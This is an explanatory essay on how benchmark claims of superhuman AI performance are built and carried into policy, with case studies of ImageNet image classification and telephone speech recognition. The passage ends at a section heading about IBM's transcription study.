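# How claims of superhuman AI performance travel from benchmarks into policy

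## How a test score becomes a comparison with people

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the National Science and Technology Council's survey of AI for federal policy. In its opening letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the government's chief technology officer, wrote that machines had surpassed humans in "some aspects of image recognition". They expected machines to surpass them on more and more tasks.

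Claims of superhuman AI performance rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. If the researchers also give the tasks to a group of people, that group's score is the human baseline. "Human parity" means that a system's score equals the baseline, and "superhuman" means that its score is higher, but readers can't tell from either term who was in the group.

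To judge the sentence in the letter, a reader would need to know which images the researchers chose, how they counted mistakes and who decided what each image showed. The reader would also need to know who looked at the images, for how long and after what preparation. Holdren and Smith conceded with the words "some aspects" that the claim had limits, though they did not state them there.

### Building the comparison

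In an invented example, a research group tests whether a model can identify birds as well as people can. The group collects 200 photographs, records the correct species for each, and decides to accept only the exact species as a right answer. It then recruits some people, sets their working conditions, and compares their percentage of right answers with the model's. Each of these decisions can change whether the model or the people score higher.

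The choice of photographs can change how the model compares with people. Field-guide pictures are sharp and well lit, while a trail camera may catch half a wing behind a reed, and switching from one to the other may not lower both scores by the same number of points. Convenience often determines the choice. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that more than a quarter drew at least some of their items from readily available data.

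The answer key can be wrong. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) identifies several faulty items in well-known tests of language understanding. In one, the passage states that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gives "true" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. A careful reader would answer "false" and lose the point, while a model trained on thousands of items from the same source may gain it by having learned statistical patterns that happen to match the key.

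The metric also affects the comparison. If the group allows five guesses per photograph, everybody's score rises, but not necessarily by the same amount. The method for scoring people matters too. For the first version of SQuAD, a reading test, the researchers took one worker's answer as the human response and marked it against other workers' answers. Declerck and colleagues think this probably made people look worse at the test than they were.

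The conditions for collecting human scores varied widely even within a single test suite. SuperGLUE is a set of ten language tasks. Its creators paid their own workers an average of $23.75 an hour, but they took some human scores from earlier studies, one of which paid an average of $3.60 an hour. On six of the tasks, people answered a random 100 questions while the systems answered all of them; for one task, those 100 made up 3 percent of the test. Declerck and colleagues suspected that low pay had lowered some human scores, though they had no experiment to prove it. They judged the comparisons too uneven to support a claim that either people or systems were ahead.

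The obvious remedy is to test people and AI systems under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would give both the same instructions, response format and access to outside tools. Researchers also need to document how the system was set up, because a model with a good prompt and a search engine can score far above the same model without them. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, therefore calls for researchers to report which version of a model they used and how they drew out its answers.

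### Which people

The word "human" in such a claim can mean an average adult, someone with a few hours of training, a working expert, the best expert available, or several people answering together. Suppose the bird model names 84 percent of the photographs correctly. The figures below are invented.

| Who sets the baseline | Their score | Model's score | Model compared with them |
|---|---|---|---|
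| Adults with no preparation (average) | 38% | 84% | Above |
| Adults after a day's training (average) | 71% | 84% | Above |
| Experienced birdwatchers (average) | 82% | 84% | Above |
| Best of twelve experienced birdwatchers | 91% | 84% | Below |
| Five experienced birdwatchers, by majority vote | 93% | 84% | Below |

A press officer could use the third row to announce that AI beats expert birdwatchers, and a sceptic could use the fourth row, from the same experiment, to announce that it does not.

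Real benchmarks use all of these groups. Burnell and colleagues want a broad group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper-secondary education. They would also replace the single human score with the share of the sample that a system outperforms, such as 70 percent. *SuperGLUE* (2019) used something closer to a trained team. Its crowd workers practised first, only those who scored at or above the median went on to the real questions, and the human answer to each question was the majority vote of five workers.

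*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set a best-expert baseline by recruiting 24 researchers to plan machine-learning experiments on eight problems. At least two worked on each problem, and only the best attempt counted. People and models had the same budget of computing and elapsed time, and the same AI assistant wrote the code for both. The top model matched the best human scores with less than half the computing, a ratio of 2.3 with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This is a demanding comparison by the field's standards, but it is with the best of two or three recruits rather than the best researcher alive, and the bottom of the interval is close to equal computing. Burnell and colleagues also note that the uncertainty of any top score is hard to estimate.

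Advice to specify which people were tested has been around for some time. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) warns against treating one population, often Western and well educated, as humanity in general. *BetterBench* (2024) gives a benchmark full marks for reporting human performance only if its makers give a human score and explain how they got it. Many makers give no human score; Bean and colleagues found a comparison with a human baseline in 32.4 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed.

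### What the two numbers can hide

A test score depends partly on luck, because the group could have chosen a different 200 photographs. The resulting variation is called sampling error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the arithmetic for AI tests. If each answer is either right or wrong, a score *s* on *n* independent questions has a standard error of √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. A score of 84 percent on 200 photographs has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the interval runs from about 79 to 89 percent. The model's two-point lead over the average birdwatcher could easily disappear with a different set of photographs.

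Questions that come in groups add to the uncertainty, since a model that misreads a passage tends to miss every question about it. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. The people are a sample too, and a different twelve birdwatchers would have scored differently. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests of AI models, therefore includes a measure of uncertainty for the human score. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

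More photographs would shrink the sampling error but wouldn't fix other problems. A written driving exam, for example, is a poor measure of driving, because a learner can pass it and still be unable to park. Psychologists would say the exam has low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. Two tests that both measure bias should rank the models similarly. But the accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, produced a ranking closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. When companies release a model, that score is often the only measure of bias they report.

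Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it meets later. Aspen Digital's primer *Benchmarks 101* (2025) describes models that detect skin cancer and score highly on a widely used image collection. When researchers tested popular models on a second benchmark, which reports results by skin tone, performance fell significantly on darker skin. The first score was correct for the images used but poorly predicted how the models would perform on other patients.

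A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so high that it can no longer separate the systems being tested. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation by checking whether the gap between the best and the fifth-best model exceeded the expected noise. By that measure, 29 of 60 language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. They point out that saturation is different from passing the human baseline, since models can all score above the baseline and still differ clearly from one another.

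Scores also hit a ceiling when experts write the answer key, because answers better than the experts' may be marked wrong. Manheim illustrates this with chess in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. For decades, grandmasters could have ranked programs sensibly by grading their moves. Once programs found better moves than grandmasters did, the same grading would have counted those moves as errors. Chess avoided this problem because programs can play one another and be ranked by the results. Medical diagnosis has no such contest, so a program that detects a tumour no radiologist can see may lose a point for it unless someone checks on the patient a year later.

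Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested for it by letting four openly available models keep writing after they had answered a question. Some produced other questions from the same test, word for word and with the correct answers, although nothing in the prompt contained them. The researchers then recalculated the scores with no credit for leaked questions. The average of one model, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, dropped from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first of the four to last. This correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions without having seen them, but two of the other models lost only about 1.5 points under the same rule. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that easy questions are the most likely to leak because they circulate most widely, which leaves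 much of the useful information in the hard ones. Outsiders can rarely check a commercial model for contamination, and most developers neither track it nor disclose it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### From the paper to the rule

A claim usually begins in a research paper, where the researchers have room to explain the limits of their result. A company or university then issues a press release, and reporters write it up. Later someone may add the score to an annual index or a chart beside results from other tests. An expert cites the chart in testimony, officials cite the testimony or the chart in a government report, and the report supports a rule or a budget line.

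The qualification can drop out at any of these steps without anyone lying. A press officer might cut it to shorten a paragraph, and a chart with one line marked "human" has no space to explain that the line represents students on one test and crowd workers on another. Small changes of wording also add up. The October 2016 letter referred to "certain specific tasks", while a second White House letter in December (Executive Office of the President, 2016) referred to "certain tasks related to intelligence".

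Researchers have studied the early part of this route most closely in health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014) reports that exaggerated news tended to accompany exaggerated press releases, though this does not prove that the releases caused the exaggeration. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) reviewed that evidence in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, noting that scientists approve university releases before they go out and that the exaggerated ones had not attracted more coverage. AI news and company announcements may work differently, but the correlation is a reason to check the institution's own summary for the lost qualification before blaming the journalist or the legislator.

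A score can acquire legal force once it reaches policy. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists several provisions of the European Union's AI Act that rely on benchmarks, including those for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. A reassessment measures the same claim again with better labels, people, data or conditions. It has to pass through all the same stages as the original score, and the rule may already be in place by the time it reaches policymakers.

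### Test, task and job

People often treat three claims as one. The first is about a test. The bird model's score of 84 percent supports the claim that it did better than certain people on these photographs under this scoring rule. The second, about the task, is that the model identifies birds better than people do in the field, where birds move, call from behind leaves and include species that nobody photographed. The third is about a job. An ecologist who surveys birds for a living also plans the route, gets the landowner's permission, notices that the marsh has dried out since last year, and signs the report.

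Outscoring people on a benchmark is weak evidence that an AI system is more capable than people in general. Aspen Digital's primer compares such a system to a calculator, which is very good at arithmetic without being smarter than people. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks. Burnell and colleagues favour testing general abilities, but they insist that anyone deploying a system must also try it on the actual work.

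A test score can understate how well a system would do at the real task, as well as overstate it. Results depend heavily on the particular examples and prompts, so a low score may only mean that the testers used poor prompts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that it is therefore difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous.

A claim about a whole job requires still more evidence than a claim about one task. A 2016 White House report distinguished between the two, predicting that AI would automate tasks and that the effect would vary by type of job. A model that identifies birds well in the field might replace the ecologist, or it might let her survey three marshes in a day and lead her employer to want more ecologists. The outcome depends on what the surveys cost and how many clients want them. Researchers can find out only by studying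 employers, including whom they hire and which parts of the work they automate.

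## Image classification: the ImageNet error rate in two White House reports

Holdren and Smith did not name a test in their October 2016 letter. A few pages into the report, the National Science and Technology Council put the error rate on ImageNet at 5 percent for humans and 3.5 percent for the best AI system. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used since its release in 2009 to train and compare image-recognition systems. The human figure came from one person, who had labelled 1,500 photographs for a paper published in 2014.

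### One annotator and 1,500 photographs

By August 2014 ImageNet held about 14 million photographs in almost 22,000 categories. Its annual contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, used 1,000 categories, including bagels, fire engines and more than a hundred breeds of dog. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and ran them on 100,000 others, whose labels the organisers kept secret.

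Every photograph has one official label, even if it shows a desk with a laptop, a mouse and a mug. A system could recognise everything in such a picture and still be marked wrong for naming a different object from the one on the label. The organisers therefore let each system give five answers for each photograph. Top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five answers matches the official label. Top-1 error is the same measure with one answer.

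*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers tested people. They built a web page that showed one test photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and the annotator clicked on up to five categories. Untrained people found this extremely hard, most often because they didn't know that the right category was on the list. The organisers relied instead on two "expert annotators", whose only expertise was practice on ImageNet's categories.

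The first annotator practised on 500 photographs, labelled 1,500 test photographs and had a top-5 error of 5.1 percent. The second practised on 100, labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0 percent. Almost half of the second annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the right category. Labelling took about a minute per photograph, though some photographs of dogs, birds and monkeys took several minutes each.

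GoogLeNet, which had won the 2014 contest, had an error of 6.8 percent on the first annotator's photographs. The annotator's error was 1.7 points lower, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.022). The two also failed on different pictures. GoogLeNet missed small or thin objects, such as a quill in somebody's hand, and struggled with colour-filtered photographs. The annotator never missed an object because it was small, but 37 percent of the annotator's errors came from confusing similar species or breeds, and another 24 percent from overlooking a category. Russakovsky and colleagues thought that practice and specialist knowledge would reduce both kinds of error. They also predicted that people would soon need "significant effort, expertise, and time" to beat the best systems.

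The paper also gives a third human error rate, for the 204 photographs that both annotators labelled. The organisers counted an answer as right if either person had got it, which gave an error of 2.4 percent against GoogLeNet's 4.9 percent. This scoring favours the pair, who had up to ten answers between them, and in practice nobody would know which of the two to believe. But it shows that the two people tended to make different mistakes, so a panel might well have beaten either of them.

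### The claim of February 2015

Five months after that paper first appeared, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by a team at Microsoft Research (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), reported a top-5 error of 4.94 percent on the full test set. The team wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first result to surpass human-level performance on the challenge, and they put the claim in their subtitle. Most of the paper is about training neural networks with many layers. It introduces an activation function whose shape the network learns, and a rule for choosing the starting weights so that signals neither grow nor shrink too much as they pass from layer to layer. The comparison with people takes up a short passage near the end, which explains that the 5.1 percent human error rate came from one well-trained annotator who had labelled 1,500 photographs but does not mention the second annotator.

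By the sampling error formula given earlier, the annotator's error rate of 0.051 on 1,500 photographs has a standard error of √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500), or about 0.0057. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 1.1 percentage points and a 95 percent interval of about 4.0 to 6.2 percent. The system's 4.94 percent is well inside that interval, and its lead over the annotator is equivalent to about two photographs in 1,500.

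Nearly all of this uncertainty is in the human error rate, because the system labelled 100,000 photographs and its interval is only about 0.13 points either way. The calculation leaves out the choice of annotator, which could matter far more. The same formula gives the second annotator an interval from about 8 to 16 percent, which doesn't overlap with the first annotator's.

The 4.94 percent error rate came from combining the outputs of six neural networks. The team's best single network did worse than the annotator, with an error rate of 5.71 percent on ImageNet's validation photographs, a separate labelled set used to check systems during development.

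Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general". They noted that machines still made obvious errors on common objects in cases that people found easy. Their own system had an error rate of 49 percent on letter openers, 38 percent on spotlights and 36 percent on restaurants. It did well on the species and breeds that the annotator had struggled to identify, correctly naming a coucal (a bird) and a komondor (a dog).

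Later in 2015 the best result fell to 3.5 percent, below the first annotator's interval. A reader in 2016 could therefore say with some confidence that the best system made fewer top-5 errors than this one person. Nobody could say the same about the two annotators' combined 2.4 percent, because that figure is based on five missed photographs.

### The two reports

The council used ImageNet to show how fast AI was improving. On a popular image-recognition challenge, it wrote, the best AI error rate had fallen from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, while the human rate was 5 percent "according to one error measure". A footnote names the contest and the metric, and describes the task as asking for an "accurate description" of each picture, which would lead many readers to imagine a written caption rather than five labels picked from a list. Neither the sentence nor the footnote mentions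 that systems and people were allowed five guesses per picture, or that the human rate was one person's score.

Three pages later, the National Science and Technology Council warned that although many models could do better than people on narrow tasks such as image labelling, even the best could fail in unpredictable ways. Its example was a picture that looks like random noise to a person but that a model confidently labels as a specific object. In another footnote, attached to its forecast about general AI, the council cautioned against assuming that a machine that can solve one task has much broader abilities. These warnings make roughly the same point as the qualification by He and colleagues.

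Officials and their readers learned the general qualifications: the task was narrow, the figure depended on the choice of metric, and the systems were brittle. They did not learn the specific ones, including that a second trained annotator had made more than twice as many errors as the first. That result had been in print since 2014, in the same table as the 5.1 percent figure.

None of the report's 23 recommendations cites the ImageNet figures, and probably none would have changed if the human error rate had been 2.4 or 12 percent. The case for more federal research money rests on economists' estimates of what research returns to the country. The recommendation for agencies that use AI to make important decisions about individuals doesn't rely on contest scores either. It asks them to take extra care that the systems work and are fair, using evidence from verification and validation.

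Recommendations 10 to 12 come closest to needing such comparisons. Under Recommendation 10, a subcommittee of the council would monitor AI and report to senior officials, especially about milestones. Recommendation 11 would extend the monitoring to other countries, and under Recommendation 12, industry would tell the government how likely companies were to reach a milestone soon. When the council asked researchers what a milestone toward general AI might be, they suggested success at broader and less structured tasks, a single method that could replace several, and progress on specific technical problems such as transferring what a system has learned to new uses. One example was a robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning. Nobody in the council's account proposed scoring higher than people on a fixed test. The recommendations don't specify how officials would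 check that a milestone had been reached, and the ImageNet figure suggests that they would have needed a way to do this.

In December 2016, the Executive Office of the President published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, the follow-up report on automation and jobs that Recommendation 15 had called for. Its introduction repeats the ImageNet figures almost word for word, keeping the phrase "according to one error measure" and the explanatory footnote. It adds that this progress may allow employers to automate a range of workplace tasks that require image understanding, and that progress on other AI challenges will bring similar economic changes.

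That addition moves from a test to a task at work within two sentences, with no workplace evidence in between. The prediction was reasonable and modestly worded ("may"), but the human error rate does little to support it. An employer may automate a task with a system that makes more mistakes than people do if the system is cheap and its mistakes are easy to fix.

The policies in the December report did not depend on the comparison either. Its three strategies were to invest in AI, educate and train workers, and support people who lose or change jobs. The Executive Office of the President wrote that most of these measures would be important with or without AI-driven automation. It relied on other researchers' estimates of the share of jobs at risk, which ranged from 9 to 47 percent over the next decade or two.

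### New photographs

The first large reassessment came more than two years after the second White House report. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from Flickr, which had supplied many of the originals, and chose uploads from a similar period. They hired crowd workers through the original crowdsourcing platform and gave them the same instructions. They then tested a wide range of published models on 10,000 of the new photographs.

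Every model did worse on the new photographs, with top-1 accuracy dropping by 11 to 14 points. The best model fell from 83 to 72 percent in top-1 accuracy and from 96 to 90 percent in top-5. Its top-5 error rate was therefore 10 percent, about twice the annotator's 5.1 percent, although no person had yet been tested on the new photographs.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the lower scores. The first was chance, but with 10,000 photographs it would move a score by about one point at most. The second was that researchers had tuned their models to the old test set over years of competition. If so, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the old ones. Across all the models, the new top-1 accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test had brought a little more than a point on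 the new one. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The remaining explanation was a distribution shift, in which the new photographs were slightly harder despite the effort to match them to the old ones, and this lowered the models' accuracy. The team could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new photographs, and it remarked that this sensitivity put claims of human-level performance into context.

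In the reassessment, researchers had tried to match the difficulty of the old and new photographs using selection frequency, which is how often annotators accept a photograph as an example of its category. A year later, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that their method of estimating this frequency introduced a statistical bias. After Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Much of the drop came from a mismatch between the two sets of photographs that the matching had failed to remove. This weakens the idea that models fail on new photographs of equal difficulty, but it doesn't settle how people would have done on the same photographs.

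### New labels

Other researchers kept the old photographs and checked their labels. ImageNet's creators had searched the web for a category name and then asked crowd workers whether each result showed that category. A worker who sees only the question "Is this a quill?" may say yes to a picture of a feather boa. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that when annotators could also choose other labels, they selected one of them at least as often as the official label for nearly 40 percent of the photographs.

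In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 validation photographs. They collected candidate labels from a group of models and kept the official label wherever all the models agreed with it. For the other 24,889 photographs, five people judged whether each candidate label applied. A photograph could now have several correct labels, and a model scored a point if its single answer matched any of them.

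Recent progress looked smaller on these labels. Among the less accurate half of the models, each extra point of accuracy on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones. Among the more accurate half, it corresponded to only 0.51. Part of the recent gain had come from learning patterns in how the official labels were chosen. Most photographs with the official label "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. A system that recognised everything and named one of the objects at random would match the official label about 30 percent of the time, whereas two leading models matched it 71 percent of the time.

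The models had an advantage over people in matching the official labels, because they had learned from 1.2 million photographs labelled by much the same procedure, while the first annotator had practised on 500. Allowing five answers per photograph would have reduced this advantage without removing it. But faults in the official labels could also hurt the models. Beyer and colleagues found that when a leading model disagreed with the official label and only one could be right, human raters now sided with the model more often.

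### Five people take the test again

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) combined new labels, new photographs and more people in one experiment. The study dropped top-5 error, partly because allowing five answers makes some questions too easy. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so anyone who recognises a turtle can list all five and be marked correct without telling them apart. Each person or model instead gave one answer per image, which was marked correct if it matched any of the image's correct labels.

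Three of the researchers spent three months writing the new answer key. They marked as right or wrong every top answer that 72 models had given for about 40,000 photographs, half from the original validation set and half from the 2019 replication. After a six-month break, five people began to train for the test. They practised on terriers, monkeys and stingrays, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories, and consulted a judge with 20 years' experience of dog shows. Each of them then labelled the same 2,000 photographs, 1,000 from each test set in a shuffled order, and could refer to the guide and 100 example pictures per category. The median time to label all 2,000 was 36 hours.

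The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models and all five people. FixRes, the best model, was trained on a billion Instagram photographs. "Objects" are the 590 categories of inanimate things; the other 410 are animals.

| | Original photographs | New photographs | Original, objects only | New, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
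| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

On the original photographs, the best model of 2020 scored above two of the five people, level with a third and below the other two. The difference between its score and person E's higher score was statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.037). On the new photographs, it scored below all five. Each person's accuracy changed by no more than one point between sets, while the models lost between 5 and 8 points. This matters to the dispute over the 2019 replication because whatever made the new photographs harder for models made almost no difference to these people.

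The split between objects and animals is just as large. All five people did better on objects than on the full test, while the best model did slightly worse. Every person misclassified the same ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models misclassified the same 27 photographs, most of them of objects, including a cup, a nail and a spotlight. Spotlights were also among the categories on which the model built by He and colleagues did worst in 2015. A single score for all 1,000 categories combines recognizing objects, at which people were clearly better, with recognizing dogs, where the models had the advantage of training on far more dogs than the people had seen.

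Shankar and colleagues compared the five people with model performance in early 2015, when the first superhuman claims appeared, and found that the people did 3 to 9 points better. By this measure, the 2015 claim was about five years early.

That conclusion calls for some caution because all five people tested co-wrote the study; the team could not easily persuade anyone else to spend so long on the test. Three of them had already seen the test photographs while writing the answer key. The other two had not, and they scored 95.7 and 97.3 percent, so memory is unlikely to explain the result. A harder problem is that the people who took the test also decided which answers were correct. Afterward, they had to judge human answers that no model had given before. They did not know who had given each answer, and model answers were mixed in, but they could still share a view of what distinguishes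 a lakeshore from a seashore. This might account for a point or so, but it seems less likely to explain a gap of 8 to 11 points on objects in the new photographs.

These five also set a very demanding human baseline, after months of preparation that no ordinary adult would do. The researchers thought the five would have scored even higher with longer training.

### The date of "superhuman"

The 2015 date remained in use after the reassessments. In October 2020, three months after the five-person study, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, published *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. The paper examined how quickly machines progress from beginner level to the level of the best people, which matters for forecasts of other abilities. For the beginner level, five people tried the task without training and had a median error rate of 19 percent with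 five answers per image. A 2012 system called AlexNet beat that with 15.3 percent. For the upper level, AI Impacts used the first annotator's 5.1 percent. It dated "superhuman" performance to 2015, three years after AlexNet, based on a system with an error rate of about 4.5 percent.

The three-year figure depends heavily on which annotator sets the upper level. The winner of the 2013 contest had a top-5 error of about 11 percent, so with the second annotator's 12.0 percent as the upper level, the crossing would have taken one year. With the five people tested in 2020 as the upper level, it would have taken at least eight, although their test used a different scoring rule. AI Impacts acknowledged that ImageNet is not a popular activity and that nobody knows how well a talented, highly trained person could do, a caveat that belongs in any forecast using the three-year figure.

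### Image models and people since 2022

By 2022 the best models were scoring above 97 percent when any correct label counted, about level with person E. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed by hand every answer marked wrong for a few top models. Nearly half were valid labels missing from the answer key. Another 40 percent were errors that any human reviewer would find obvious. The researchers collected 68 of the worst errors into a test on which, they argued, a good model should be almost perfect. Models that matched a highly trained person's average score were still making some errors that such a person would hardly ever make.

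The gap on unfamiliar pictures has since closed as well. *LAION-C* (2025) tested people and models on the same photographs, distorted in ways that were probably absent from the models' training data, such as being turned into mosaics or partly covered. On mosaics and pictures with glitches, people still beat most models, but the best models matched them or did slightly better. When objects were covered or brightness was altered, the models were usually ahead. A few years earlier, people had outperformed models by a wide margin on distorted pictures.

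He and colleagues also named context as a weakness of their system in 2015. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) tested models on photographs of complex social behaviour, where describing the scene well requires working out what people are doing with one another. Older models did poorly, but recent multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, wrote descriptions similar to people's. The broad claim that the Microsoft team declined to make in 2015 is much easier to defend now, but the evidence for it comes from these later tests, not from the 4.94 percent error rate.

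Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators to recheck ImageNet's validation photographs. They found that about 12 percent of the official labels were wrong, that a third of the photographs deserved more than one label, and that 3.8 percent showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. In 2014 Russakovsky and colleagues had estimated that only 0.3 percent of the labels were wrong, after checking the photographs that GoogLeNet or the first annotator had misclassified. If the test photographs are as badly labelled as the validation photographs, a system with a top-5 error of 3.5 percent must have given a wrong official label as one of its five answers for at least 8 percent of them. The first annotator, with an error of 5.1 percent, must have done so for at least 7 percent.

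The correction also changes how models compare. Models trained specifically on ImageNet gained at most 1.2 points from the new labels, whereas multimodal language models gained 5 to 6. The original labels had understated the accuracy of these general-purpose models, probably because they had not learned the patterns in those labels.

Harder tests can have the same problem. Researchers often build them from photographs that models seem to get wrong, which can include photographs that the model classified correctly but that have the wrong label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36 percent of the photographs in one such test, ImageNet-Hard, are mislabeled. Part of that estimate depends on a single annotator, but even if the true figure were much lower, it would be difficult to treat a model's low score on the test as evidence that people classify images better.

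Human annotators can no longer settle these disputes alone. In a case study by Volkov and colleagues, trained annotators took a second look at difficult photographs on which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, had disagreed with them. In about half of the cases, they accepted the model's answer or added it to their own.

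## Speech recognition: human parity on recorded telephone calls

In October 2016, the month the White House published its first AI report, Microsoft announced a system that "recognizes the words in a conversation as well as a person does". Microsoft had compared the system with professional transcribers doing their regular work, using a test set of recorded telephone calls that speech researchers had shared since 2000. Five months later, IBM reported that other transcribers, working more carefully on the same calls, had made fewer mistakes. Microsoft announced parity again in August 2017, after matching their lower error rate on one half of the test.

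### Counting wrong words

An ImageNet system picks from a fixed list of labels, but a speech recogniser can write anything. Researchers therefore compare its text with a reference transcript and count the substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word). The word error rate, or WER, is the total divided by the number of words in the reference:

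WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a caller says "well I was going to call her back on Friday" and the system writes "well I is going to call back on a Friday". The system has substituted "is" for "was", deleted "her" and inserted "a". The word error rate is these three errors divided by the ten words the caller said, or 30 percent. Because insertions count as errors, a system that adds enough words can score above 100 percent.

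The formula weights every word equally, so dropping "not" from "I did not sign it" counts the same as dropping "well" from the start of a sentence.

The reference transcript can also be wrong. When people read aloud, researchers have the text they read from, but for conversation, as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out, the only ground truth is another human transcript. Transcribers can make mistakes because speakers swallow syllables and refer to things that only the two of them know about. A low error rate on conversation therefore partly measures agreement with whoever wrote the reference.

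### Strangers, relatives and a weekly batch of recordings

The test set came from an evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran in 2000. It has two parts, each with about 21,000 words and 40 speakers. In the 2.1-hour Switchboard part, strangers discuss an assigned topic such as sports or politics. In the 1.6-hour CallHome part, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

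Switchboard had been a hard test for two decades. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports that a good system had an error rate of 43 percent in 1995, the University of Cambridge reached 19.3 percent in 2000, and IBM reached 8.0 percent by 2015. It put the human rate at about 4 percent, a figure the field had cited for years. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues looked for the origin of that figure and found only a reference to a "personal communication", as they report in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016).

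The Microsoft team made its own measurement of the human error rate. The company already sent dozens of hours of recordings to a commercial transcription firm every week. One person typed a transcript from scratch, and a second listened and corrected it. One week the team added the test calls to the batch without telling the transcribers about the experiment.

The transcribers heard the same audio as the system, cut into short segments from one side of a call at a time. Separating the speakers made the job easier, but it also removed the other half of the conversation. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9 percent on Switchboard and 11.3 percent on CallHome. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.9 and 11.1 percent in October 2016, and 5.8 and 11.0 percent by the February 2017 revision of the paper.

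On Switchboard, a lead of 0.1 points is about 21 words out of 21,400. In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), Stolcke and Droppo, who had both worked on the parity paper, applied three statistical tests to the results and found no significant difference between people and the machine.

The choice of callers also adds uncertainty. Stolcke and Droppo found that the human error rate on Switchboard averaged 6.2 percent per speaker, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. With 40 speakers, the standard error is 3.4/√40, or 0.54 points, so a different 40 callers could easily have moved the human figure by a point. They would probably have moved the machine's figure in the same direction, since the same speakers tended to be hard for both to transcribe.

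Xiong and colleagues specified that their human figure was the error rate of a trained professional "working in industry-standard speech transcript production". Microsoft's announcement first referred to "a person", though it also mentioned professional transcriptionists and warned that parity did not mean perfection. Later in the announcement, Geoffrey Zweig, who managed the research group, said the team still had to make the technology work at parties, on the highway, with several people talking, and for voices of every age and accent.

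### IBM tests more careful transcribers

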